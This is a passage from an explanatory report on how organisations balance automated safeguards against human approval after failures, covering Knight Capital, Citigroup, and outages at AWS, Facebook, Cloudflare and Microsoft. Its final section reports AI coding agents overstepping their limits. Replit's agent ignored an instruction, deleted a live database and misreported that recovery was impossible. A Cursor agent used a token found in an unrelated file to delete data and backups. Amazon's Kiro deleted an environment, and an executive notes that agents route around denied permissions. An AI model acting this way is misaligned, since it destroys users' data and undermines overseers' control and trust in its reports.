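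3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, starting on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that activates a particular feature.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked.

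The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 500 shares, any of the first seven servers would buy 500 and stop, but the eighth would keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the order had been filled, but SMARS never received that information.

### Forty-five minutes

The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

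In the 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Knight had a control that capped the price of an order, but it didn't apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened.

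The unwanted positions collected in an account whose $2 million limit wasn't automatically connected to the router. At the market open, senior staff saw the account growing on a risk monitor called PMON, which relied entirely on people watching it. PMON sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. On busy days it fell behind and showed wrong figures. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

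Automation complacency is a poor explanation for the 45 minutes, because people noticed early on that something was wrong but didn't know what to switch off. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They tried an obvious fix, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses accelerated. Like the Therac-25 operators who pressed P, Knight's staff could act but had very little information to guide them.

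Nobody could have approved 4 million trades one at a time, but disconnecting the router would have taken a single decision. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

### What the SEC criticised

The SEC's main criticisms can be sorted by the remedy each one implies:

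| What Knight lacked | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| A check comparing orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Software safeguard |
| A limit on the whole firm's exposure that blocked further orders | Software safeguard |
| Automatic alerts from the risk monitor | Software safeguard |
| A second technician to review the installation | Operator discipline |
| A procedure for acting on the error e-mails | Operator discipline |
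| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Operator discipline |
| Thorough reviews of its own controls | Operator discipline |

The SEC found that staff lacked instructions for disconnecting. It did not find that they lacked permission, so providing such guidance doesn't count as restoring human authority. The SEC accepted that automated trading benefits investors through faster execution and some lower costs, and it wanted controls to keep up. It didn't ask for automated trading to be withdrawn or for people to approve orders.

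The check on orders leaving SMARS could be a nearly independent safeguard. It would only need to compare the customer's order with the router's purchases, so it could detect the router buying a fiftieth batch of 500 shares for a 500-share order without any information about Power Peg. If it ran separately from SMARS, it would catch almost any fault that made the router trade too much.

The SEC also wrote that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably true, but the hospital guide to root cause analysis ranks double-checks among its weaker remedies, because a second person can miss the same thing. A double-check would also have caught only this mistake, and the SEC criticised Knight for fixing past problems too narrowly. In October 2011, a trading desk had accidentally used test data to quote real prices, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million.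 Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw objects to treating the SEC's order as a postmortem. He argues that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that listing what people could have done doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He also points out that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for American aviation.

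Experiments give some support to his worry about "if only" reasoning. Morris, Moore and Sim, in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, found that after people came up with an "if only" thought about an accident, many of them chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. The SEC largely avoided this focus on human error, since much of its case concerned automatic limits. But the double-check is the easiest part of the order to remember, and someone who remembers only that could conclude that Knight's problem was a careless technician.

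### The rule came first, and the software lesson came later

Automatic trading limits predate Knight's failure, although people sometimes describe them as a response to it. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, although the SEC gave them until that November for some requirements. The case against Knight was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

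Knight reviewed its controls before the July deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. The case is therefore better evidence of how a firm can fail to apply a known safeguard than of how a disaster leads to a new one.

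Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC in 2012, said that other automatic limits, known as circuit breakers, had reduced the impact of Knight's failure by halting trading in individual stocks with large price swings (statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC*, 2012). These circuit breakers were adopted after the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

The other common simplification is that Knight's failure proved that software installation should be automated. This reading appeared within weeks, before the SEC had published any findings. TechWell's *What Knight Capital Group Needs to Know about DevOps* (2012) connected the failure to DevOps, a set of practices for building and releasing software that relies heavily on automation. The best-known version is *Knightmare* (Seven, 2014), a blog post that grew out of a conference talk on automated deployment.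 Seven, who had no part in the events, argues that any process in which people read and follow instructions is risky, and that automated installation and testing would have prevented the error. He also writes, incorrectly, that Knight went bankrupt; it survived on about $400 million of rescue money and merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013.

Automated installation might well have helped, but the SEC didn't recommend it in its order. The SEC wanted a second person to check the first person's work, which is nearly the opposite advice. One reader replied to Seven that in some fields computers should make no decision without human validation, so the case can be used to argue for either more automation or more human control.

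According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an account based partly on what insiders said, the operations team already used a script to copy the code. The script couldn't connect to one server, skipped it and reported success. If that is right, automation caused the missed server, which further undermines Seven's lesson. But the writer calls the story second- or third-hand and gives the number of servers as ten, when the SEC found eight, so the account is too weak to overturn the official one.

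### Kill switches and Regulation SCI

Knight itself changed both people and controls. In September 2012, chief executive Tom Joyce said the firm would soon name a new risk officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). In the insider account, the engineer who installed the code still worked there in 2016, but the company had replaced every manager above him, up to the chief technology officer. If this is true, the firm disciplined the people who had set up the process.

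The settlement in October 2013 included a $12 million penalty and a review by an independent consultant. The consultant had to examine how Knight wrote and installed software, how staff responded to incidents, and whether firm-wide exposure limits automatically blocked orders. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but had to accept the recommendations if they couldn't agree. It also couldn't dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval. The consultant had to check the changes again within 180 days of their certification. These terms are stronger than those of most remedies, but the order required the consultant to report to the firm and the SEC, not to the public.

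For the wider market, the most popular idea was a kill switch at the exchanges. Nearly everyone at an SEC meeting in October 2012 supported it, but according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* they could not agree on its design. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) describes the disagreement over human control. Jamil Nazrali of the investment firm Citadel wanted each trading firm to have a manual switch for its own runaway trades. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade thought automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones, because they are as likely to malfunction as any other software. Joyce had also warned against a "big red button" that would shut down a whole firm over a problem in one area.

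Steinberg's concern is reasonable, since wrongly cutting off a broker can leave its customers unable to trade. But a manual switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it, and Knight's staff, who had 45 minutes to use their judgment, made things worse.

The exchanges moved slowly until August 2013, when a different failure stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares for part of a day and put pressure on them. Mary Jo White, the new head of the SEC, called in the exchanges' leaders, and the SEC (2013) then published an action list that included rules for kill switches. Some exchanges already had kill switches. In a joint reply, FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure*, the share exchanges reported that they had been working on a common design for a year, and the options exchanges agreed to improve their existing switches.

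Nasdaq began offering its kill switch in March 2014. According to a filing published by the SEC (2014), a trading firm sets a daily limit on the value of its trades and gets e-mails as it reaches 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of that limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, Nasdaq's system automatically cancels its open orders, with a few exceptions, and refuses new ones. To resume trading, the firm must contact Nasdaq's staff and explain why the switch tripped and why it is safe to trade again.

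In this design, software stops the trading because people are too slow to do it, and people handle the restart, when there is time to think. The automatic stop is a software safeguard, but the restart requires human approval, which modestly increases human authority.

Nasdaq's switch was also voluntary, and a firm could raise its own limit during the day. It covered only trades on Nasdaq, but Knight's router sent orders to several venues. The filing describes the limit as "net" in some places and as the value of executed orders in others. If the limit lets purchases and sales cancel out, Knight's final exposure would have counted as about $350 million, not $6.65 billion, and a high limit might not have tripped until late.

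Knight's failure also sped up rules for the exchanges' own technology. Within days, BenefitsPRO (2012) reported that the SEC was hurrying its plans to require exchanges to ensure the capacity and integrity of their systems. The SEC proposed the rules in 2013, and White promised to press ahead with them after the Nasdaq failure. They became Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). According to Kitchen Soap, the regulation is aimed mainly at exchanges. It is therefore an odd remedy for Knight's failure, which happened in the broker's systems while the exchanges' systems worked.

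European rules went further in giving people a role. Under MiFID II, an EU law that took effect in 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must set trading limits in advance and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. It also may not introduce or substantially change an algorithm without the approval of someone designated by senior management. Like Nasdaq's restart procedure, the approval requirement has a person make the decision when there is time to make it. Knight had no such requirement for installing code.

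### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A failure at Citigroup's London trading firm ten years later shows the risk of a system that warns people instead of stopping them. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, and created an order for $444 billion.

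The trader checked the order, but a price feed was down and the software used a default price of minus one. The box the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58 million, which seemed right for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which stopped part of the order. Most were soft alerts, which the trader could override all at once without reading them, and the trader did so. One soft alert should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed that the figure was unavailable because market data was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm an order worth about $196 billion.

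| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, while the people assigned to monitor trading stopped none of it. The desk that normally watched these orders was short of staff and had handed over to another desk that morning because of planned leave. The second desk didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders while it looked for an outside cause of the falling market. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after it was over and followed up four hours later.

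At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader saw an unexpected position on a risk screen. By 9:10 the trader had found the cause and cancelled everything, which ended the incident. Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader had clear information and a way to cancel, and took about three minutes to do what had taken Knight's staff 45, though the trader had the advantage of knowing which order to check.

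The FCA's central criticism was that Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, agreed that such a block was the main protection against this sort of typing error, and criticised how easily traders could click through the warnings. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. They also criticised the monitoring by staff, and they saw some use in soft alerts. The FCA thought that well-designed pop-ups can make traders pause.

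Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion and cut the limit for each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order. But it is nearly 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could still get through. A much lower limit would block legitimate trades, and someone would need authority to make exceptions.

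Citigroup had used that kind of human exception before. After a mistaken trade cost it $2.7 million in May 2018, the firm told the PRA that traders would need a senior desk head's approval before placing orders with no price limit. It also made its software check orders against the exchanges' size limits. The desk head's approval is a real approval gate, and it covers a small number of risky orders, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem.

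The case also shows how a software safeguard can weaken without anyone removing it. One control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, during the pandemic's market volatility, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the mistake, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and in 2024 Citigroup still had problems that it planned to fix by the end of 2025.

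## Cloud outages and the tools that followed

The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have saved Knight Capital. Cloud companies, which rent computing power and storage to other businesses, tend to respond to a technician's mistake by changing the tools instead. A single fault at a large provider can disable thousands of companies' websites and apps, so providers have had to explain many failures in public.

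### Blameless postmortems and the faulty tool

These companies prefer to fix tools partly because of how they investigate outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff about running large online services, recommends blameless postmortems, whose writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The writers record what happened, how staff restored service and what the company will change.

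One reason for this is that engineers who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Another is that the system approach assumes people will make mistakes, so it treats an operator's ability to shut down a service with a slip as evidence of a fault in the tool. John Allspaw, who objected to treating the SEC's order as a postmortem, had promoted blameless postmortems at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012.

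The Google book gives the example of an automated system that erased the disks of machines Google was retiring. After it had erased one rack, a later step failed, and someone restarted the process to find out why. The list of machines left to erase was now empty, but the software treated an empty list as a list of every machine. Within minutes it was erasing disks across the network that delivers Google's content from sites near its users. Other machines took over the traffic, so few users noticed, but engineers spent about two days reinstalling everything. Google then added more checks to the automation, including a limit on how fast it could act.

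A blameless postmortem rules out punishing the operator but doesn't give them any new authority. Engineers usually write it, and like the Swedish investigators, they are likely to settle on changing the software because they can do that themselves.

### A mistyped command at Amazon

S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds files for many websites. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer was investigating slow billing software on 28 February 2017. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, the engineer ran a command to take a few servers out of service, but mistyped an input and removed far more than intended.

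Some of those servers ran the index that records where every file is, and others ran the system that finds space for new files. AWS had to restart both completely, which it hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much in that time that the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers couldn't store new files normally until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the individual entries on its public status page because the software for editing them relied on S3.

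King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, blamed the outage on a typo. AWS said the engineer was authorised and was following an established playbook, and it faulted the tool for allowing too much capacity to be removed too quickly. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

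Suppose a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 70, and an engineer trying to remove 5 servers types 50 by mistake. The old tool removes all 50, while the new one stops at 30 and customers notice nothing. If the new tool also removes only one server a minute, the engineer has half an hour to notice the mistake before the tool reaches the limit. The slower pace is a software safeguard, but it also makes the engineer's existing ability to cancel the command much more useful.

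AWS started auditing its other tools for similar checks, which Knight had failed to do after its test-data mistake in 2011. It also brought forward work on dividing the index into smaller parts, so that a failure would affect fewer customers and a restart would be quicker. It announced no approval gate, retraining or punishment.

It is harder to establish whether the limits lasted. AWS promises a public summary after its most serious failures, covering the causes and the actions taken, and keeps each summary online for at least five years. That is more than most companies offer, but AWS doesn't promise to report later on whether the actions worked or are still in place, so outsiders wouldn't know if someone had since lowered the minimum.

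### Facebook's broken audit tool

Facebook disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021 even though it had a safeguard against bad commands. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network connecting its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess available capacity, and it disconnected every data centre. Data Center Dynamics reported that a bug in Facebook's software for auditing such commands kept it from stopping this one.

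Another automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell computers where to find its sites, were designed to withdraw their own routes from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But this time every location had lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew their routes. The servers still worked, according to Communications of the ACM, but nobody outside Facebook's network could reach them.

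The outage lasted about seven hours and also took down Instagram and WhatsApp. Employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's login system, which slowed the repair. Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, defended the strict security as worth the slower repair, because it protects the company every day and outages like this should be rare.

He promised better testing and more drills. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add, so it is unclear whether Facebook only fixed the bug or also added a second, separate check. A second check would matter more, because if Facebook only repaired the audit tool, it would still rely on a single piece of software to stop a bad command from affecting the whole network.

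### When the automation makes the mistake

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. No one had typed a bad command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The fast edit that made the Therac-25 fail also triggered a race condition.

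DynamoDB's automation kept hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner wrote plans listing which servers should receive traffic, and three copies of a program called the Enactor put the plans into effect. The three copies ran independently in separate locations, so that one could fail without stopping the others. Late on 19 October, they interfered with each other:

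1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing new plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor began its routine deletion of old plans, including the one that had just gone into effect. The main address now had no servers behind it.
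5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, so none of the Enactors could apply a new plan to repair the damage.

The address vanished at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

The outage continued after the address was fixed. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. Its attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, so engineers tried several things before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators end up handling whatever designers haven't worked out how to automate.

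Later that morning, health checks began failing on working equipment because new machines had joined before their network settings arrived. Automatic failover responded by taking healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on about four and a half hours later, at 2:09 p.m.

AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although the fault had appeared in only one region. In the same announcement, it said it would fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. It set no date, and neither condition gave a person a say over future plans.

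Having people approve every change to hundreds of thousands of records would make little sense, but a narrower rule could work, such as requiring a person's approval before software empties the record for a main address. AWS didn't say whether its new protections would include anything like this.

Another AWS change limits how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. It resembles the limit AWS put on its S3 tool eight years earlier, but it restrains a software decision instead of a command typed by a person.

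### Cloudflare's limit and its kill switch

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two outages within three weeks in late 2025. In each, a safeguard helped cause the outage.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the first outage in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots. The software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200 to restrict its memory use. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and put in an older file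 by hand, and most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the trouble began.

On 5 December, engineers were changing Cloudflare's firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered an old bug that broke about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Engineers reversed the kill switch, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

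Cloudflare said it would both add automated safeguards and make it easier for staff to intervene. After the November outage, it promised to check its own files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more kill switches for individual features. After the December outage, it stopped making changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. It then announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which would release configuration changes in stages and automatically reverse them if something went wrong, as Cloudflare already did with new software. It also planned to make emergency access easier for staff, because the outages had made some of its tools hard to reach.

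The staged releases are software safeguards. The feature kill switches and emergency access restore some human authority to stop or repair the system, provided that a person triggers them. Routine decisions remain automated.

### Microsoft's November 2026 outage

The trouble in Microsoft's systems in November 2026 came from automatic rerouting, one of the oldest safeguards in cloud computing, in which software moves traffic from a failed server to healthy ones. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the problem to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect people to Exchange Online, its e-mail service. The defect made the servers stop responding under heavy load.

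Microsoft introduced the defect in July but missed it because its load tests used servers with fewer processor cores, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026). On 12 November, North American use peaked while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service and the same gateways were also handling traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, which had moved to them about 15 hours earlier. Microsoft's final report attributes the servers' absence to planned maintenance, but its preliminary report, as described in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), had blamed an unrelated fault.

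Rerouting spread the failure by adding traffic to the servers that still worked. With 14 of every 100 servers missing, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more traffic than usual. If 20 of those freeze and software moves their traffic too, the remaining 66 each carry about 52% more than usual, which makes them more likely to freeze as well. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding, and the partitions meant to keep the failure within one region did not work.

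People then had to do most of the recovery. Automated recovery wasn't designed for a failure this broad, and the usual tools for undoing a change were little help with one made months earlier. Restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic. Infoblox measured connection attempts up to 68% above normal as phones and computers kept retrying, while responses were about 73% below normal. Engineers restored an earlier version of the code and brought the servers back in batches.

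Microsoft said the incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported losing service for nearly 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that the planned repairs run into 2027 and that some have no date, so it is too early to judge them.

### Counting causes and fixes

A few spectacular outages can't show what usually goes wrong. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied failures at three large internet services. Operator error was the largest cause of failures at two of the services, and it also contributed the most to repair time at two of the three. The most common operator errors were configuration mistakes.

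Google later counted the triggers in thousands of its own postmortems from 2010 to 2017. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) reports that new software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%. Google's categories differ from those in the older study, so these figures don't show whether operators have become more careful since 2003. A bad configuration installed by an engineer would probably count as an operator error in the older study and as a configuration change in Google's. The spread of blameless postmortems could therefore reduce the recorded share of human error even if people made just as many mistakes.

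*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined the causes and fixes of 152 severe incidents affecting Microsoft Teams. About 40% came from bugs in code or configuration, and the rest had other causes, such as problems with infrastructure, deployment or the services Teams depended on. Staff ended about 80% of the incidents without fixing any code or configuration, often by undoing a recent change or moving traffic elsewhere.

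This helps explain why companies value quick reversal so much. It also suggests why Microsoft's 2026 outage lasted so long, since neither of those usual methods worked for Exchange Online. But the study covers only one service at one company, and it counts how staff ended each incident, which can differ from what the company changed afterwards.

### Do more guardrails mean more outages?

One argument against adding safeguards is that they can also fail. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 597 outages at 32 services and found that backup equipment often wasn't enough, because the software that detects failures and switches to the backup had faults too.

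A safeguard can fail to prevent harm, or it can cause harm itself. Facebook's audit tool failed to stop a bad command, which left the network no worse off than if the tool hadn't existed, unless engineers had become less careful because they trusted it. Cloudflare's limit on file size and Microsoft's rerouting both caused harm. Whether a safeguard that can do harm is worth having depends on how often it is needed.

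For example, suppose engineers issue two commands a year that would each cause an outage, and a safeguard stops 99% of them but causes an outage of its own once every ten years. The safeguard reduces outages from 2 a year to 2 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12, or about one every eight years. If engineers issue such a command only once in 20 years, the same safeguard roughly doubles the number of outages, from 0.05 a year to about 0.1.

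Defenders of automated limits reply that people are too slow to replace them. Cloudflare's bad change spread in seconds, and AWS's engineers, who were already looking, took 50 minutes to find an empty DNS record. I think the defenders are right about the first few seconds of a failure, but their argument best supports simple limits on speed and quantity, which also give people time to act, as the slower S3 tool does.

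More elaborate safety checks are easier to defeat. In July 2026, a bug in Microsoft's automated system for network maintenance removed routes from far more devices than intended, according to PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*. Messageware, a software vendor, argues that a bug elsewhere in the automation had corrupted the information the safety check received. A check on the software's planned action can't detect this kind of error unless it also receives the original request. If an engineer asks for maintenance on 5 devices and the software turns that into 500, the check has to compare the 500 with the 5, which it must get directly from the engineer's request.

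## AI coding agents and the return of human review

Comparing an action with the original request is harder when the request is in plain English and software works out the steps. A programmer gives an AI coding agent a goal, such as fixing a fault, and the agent writes code and runs commands until it meets that goal. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three of these agents deleted systems or data that people were using. Amazon, which owned one of the agents, responded partly by requiring a second person's approval.

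### Amazon's Kiro deletes an environment

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. That December, engineers at AWS let Kiro change a live system, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. A 13-hour interruption followed in mainland China, affecting Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The technology news site GeekWire compared the sources' account with Amazon's.

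Amazon replied in February 2026 that this was a very limited event in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that the cause was user error. An engineer had used a misconfigured role, which granted more permissions than it should have. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless users change that setting, so this was "not an AI autonomy issue". AWS never released its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check either version.

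The two accounts are compatible, because the outage required both an agent that tried to delete the environment and a role whose permissions allowed the deletion. Amazon traced the cause only as far as the role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with someone typing commands by hand. The permissions would have allowed the deletion in those cases too, but an engineer with the same role would probably hesitate before deleting a working environment to repair it.

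Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security executive, has described this as a typical problem with agents. In a June 2026 interview, summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that an agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, and that refusing it permission doesn't help because it looks for another way to reach the same goal. If he is right, correcting one role would protect Amazon less than its statement suggests.

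In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect a product. He writes a sarcastic newsletter about AWS and is hardly neutral, but he is right that the response was unusual for AWS. When an engineer's typing mistake took down S3 in 2017, AWS faulted the tool for allowing it. This time it faulted the user, who became what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

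Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If a second engineer has to agree before anything can change there, the rule is an approval gate that restores human authority. However, The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. A peer would see the command that deletes the environment if they had to approve each change, but not if they only approved an hour of access.

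### Two deleted databases

Replit, a company whose agent builds apps from written instructions, had a similar failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor trying the product, wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also reported, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

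Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three main changes. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make restoring a backup easier, and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it touch the code. The planning mode restores some human authority, because Lemkin had been relying on an instruction that the agent could ignore. Easier restoration limits the damage but doesn't prevent another deletion. Separating the databases is close to an independent safeguard, provided the agent can't find another way into the live one.

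Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. By his account, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane criticised Railway for carrying out such a command without asking for confirmation.

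Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had restored the data and changed the interface the agent had used so that it now delays deletions. The delay is also close to an independent safeguard, because it works regardless of why the agent issued the command. Nobody has to approve a deletion, but customers have time to notice and cancel it, which nine seconds would rarely allow.

### The March 2026 outages

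Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders worldwide. During an outage on 5 March, shoppers had trouble checking out and seeing prices for about six hours. Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders in that outage, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

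The *Financial Times* then reported on an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the original story, including its claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

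Amazon published a denial on 11 March, and its spokespeople gave further details to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. The accounts differ on several points:

| | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Required for junior and mid-level engineers | Not required |
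| Meeting about the outages | Mandatory "deep dive" | Routine weekly review |
| AWS | Earlier incidents there also involved AI tools | Not involved in the March incidents |

Amazon also says in its post that the *Financial Times* "corrected some of its initial assertions", but it doesn't specify which ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the post whether the newspaper still stood by its report of the approval rule or its account of the causes.

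*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the internal briefing, and that the second lacked the reference to generative AI. Someone may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. In its post, Amazon disputes what the press concluded from the documents but doesn't call the quotations false.

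Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI-assisted change. In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one user's error spread too far. But the engineer was acting on the tool's advice, so it seems fair to call the change AI-assisted even if a person wrote every line.

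Human approval may not prevent that kind of error. A person was already in control and accepted the advice, which looks like automation bias. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki page was out of date. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. That guidance relies on operator discipline and probably helps only until another page goes out of date. Limiting how far one engineer's change can spread would address the cause Amazon identified.

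### The 90-day reset

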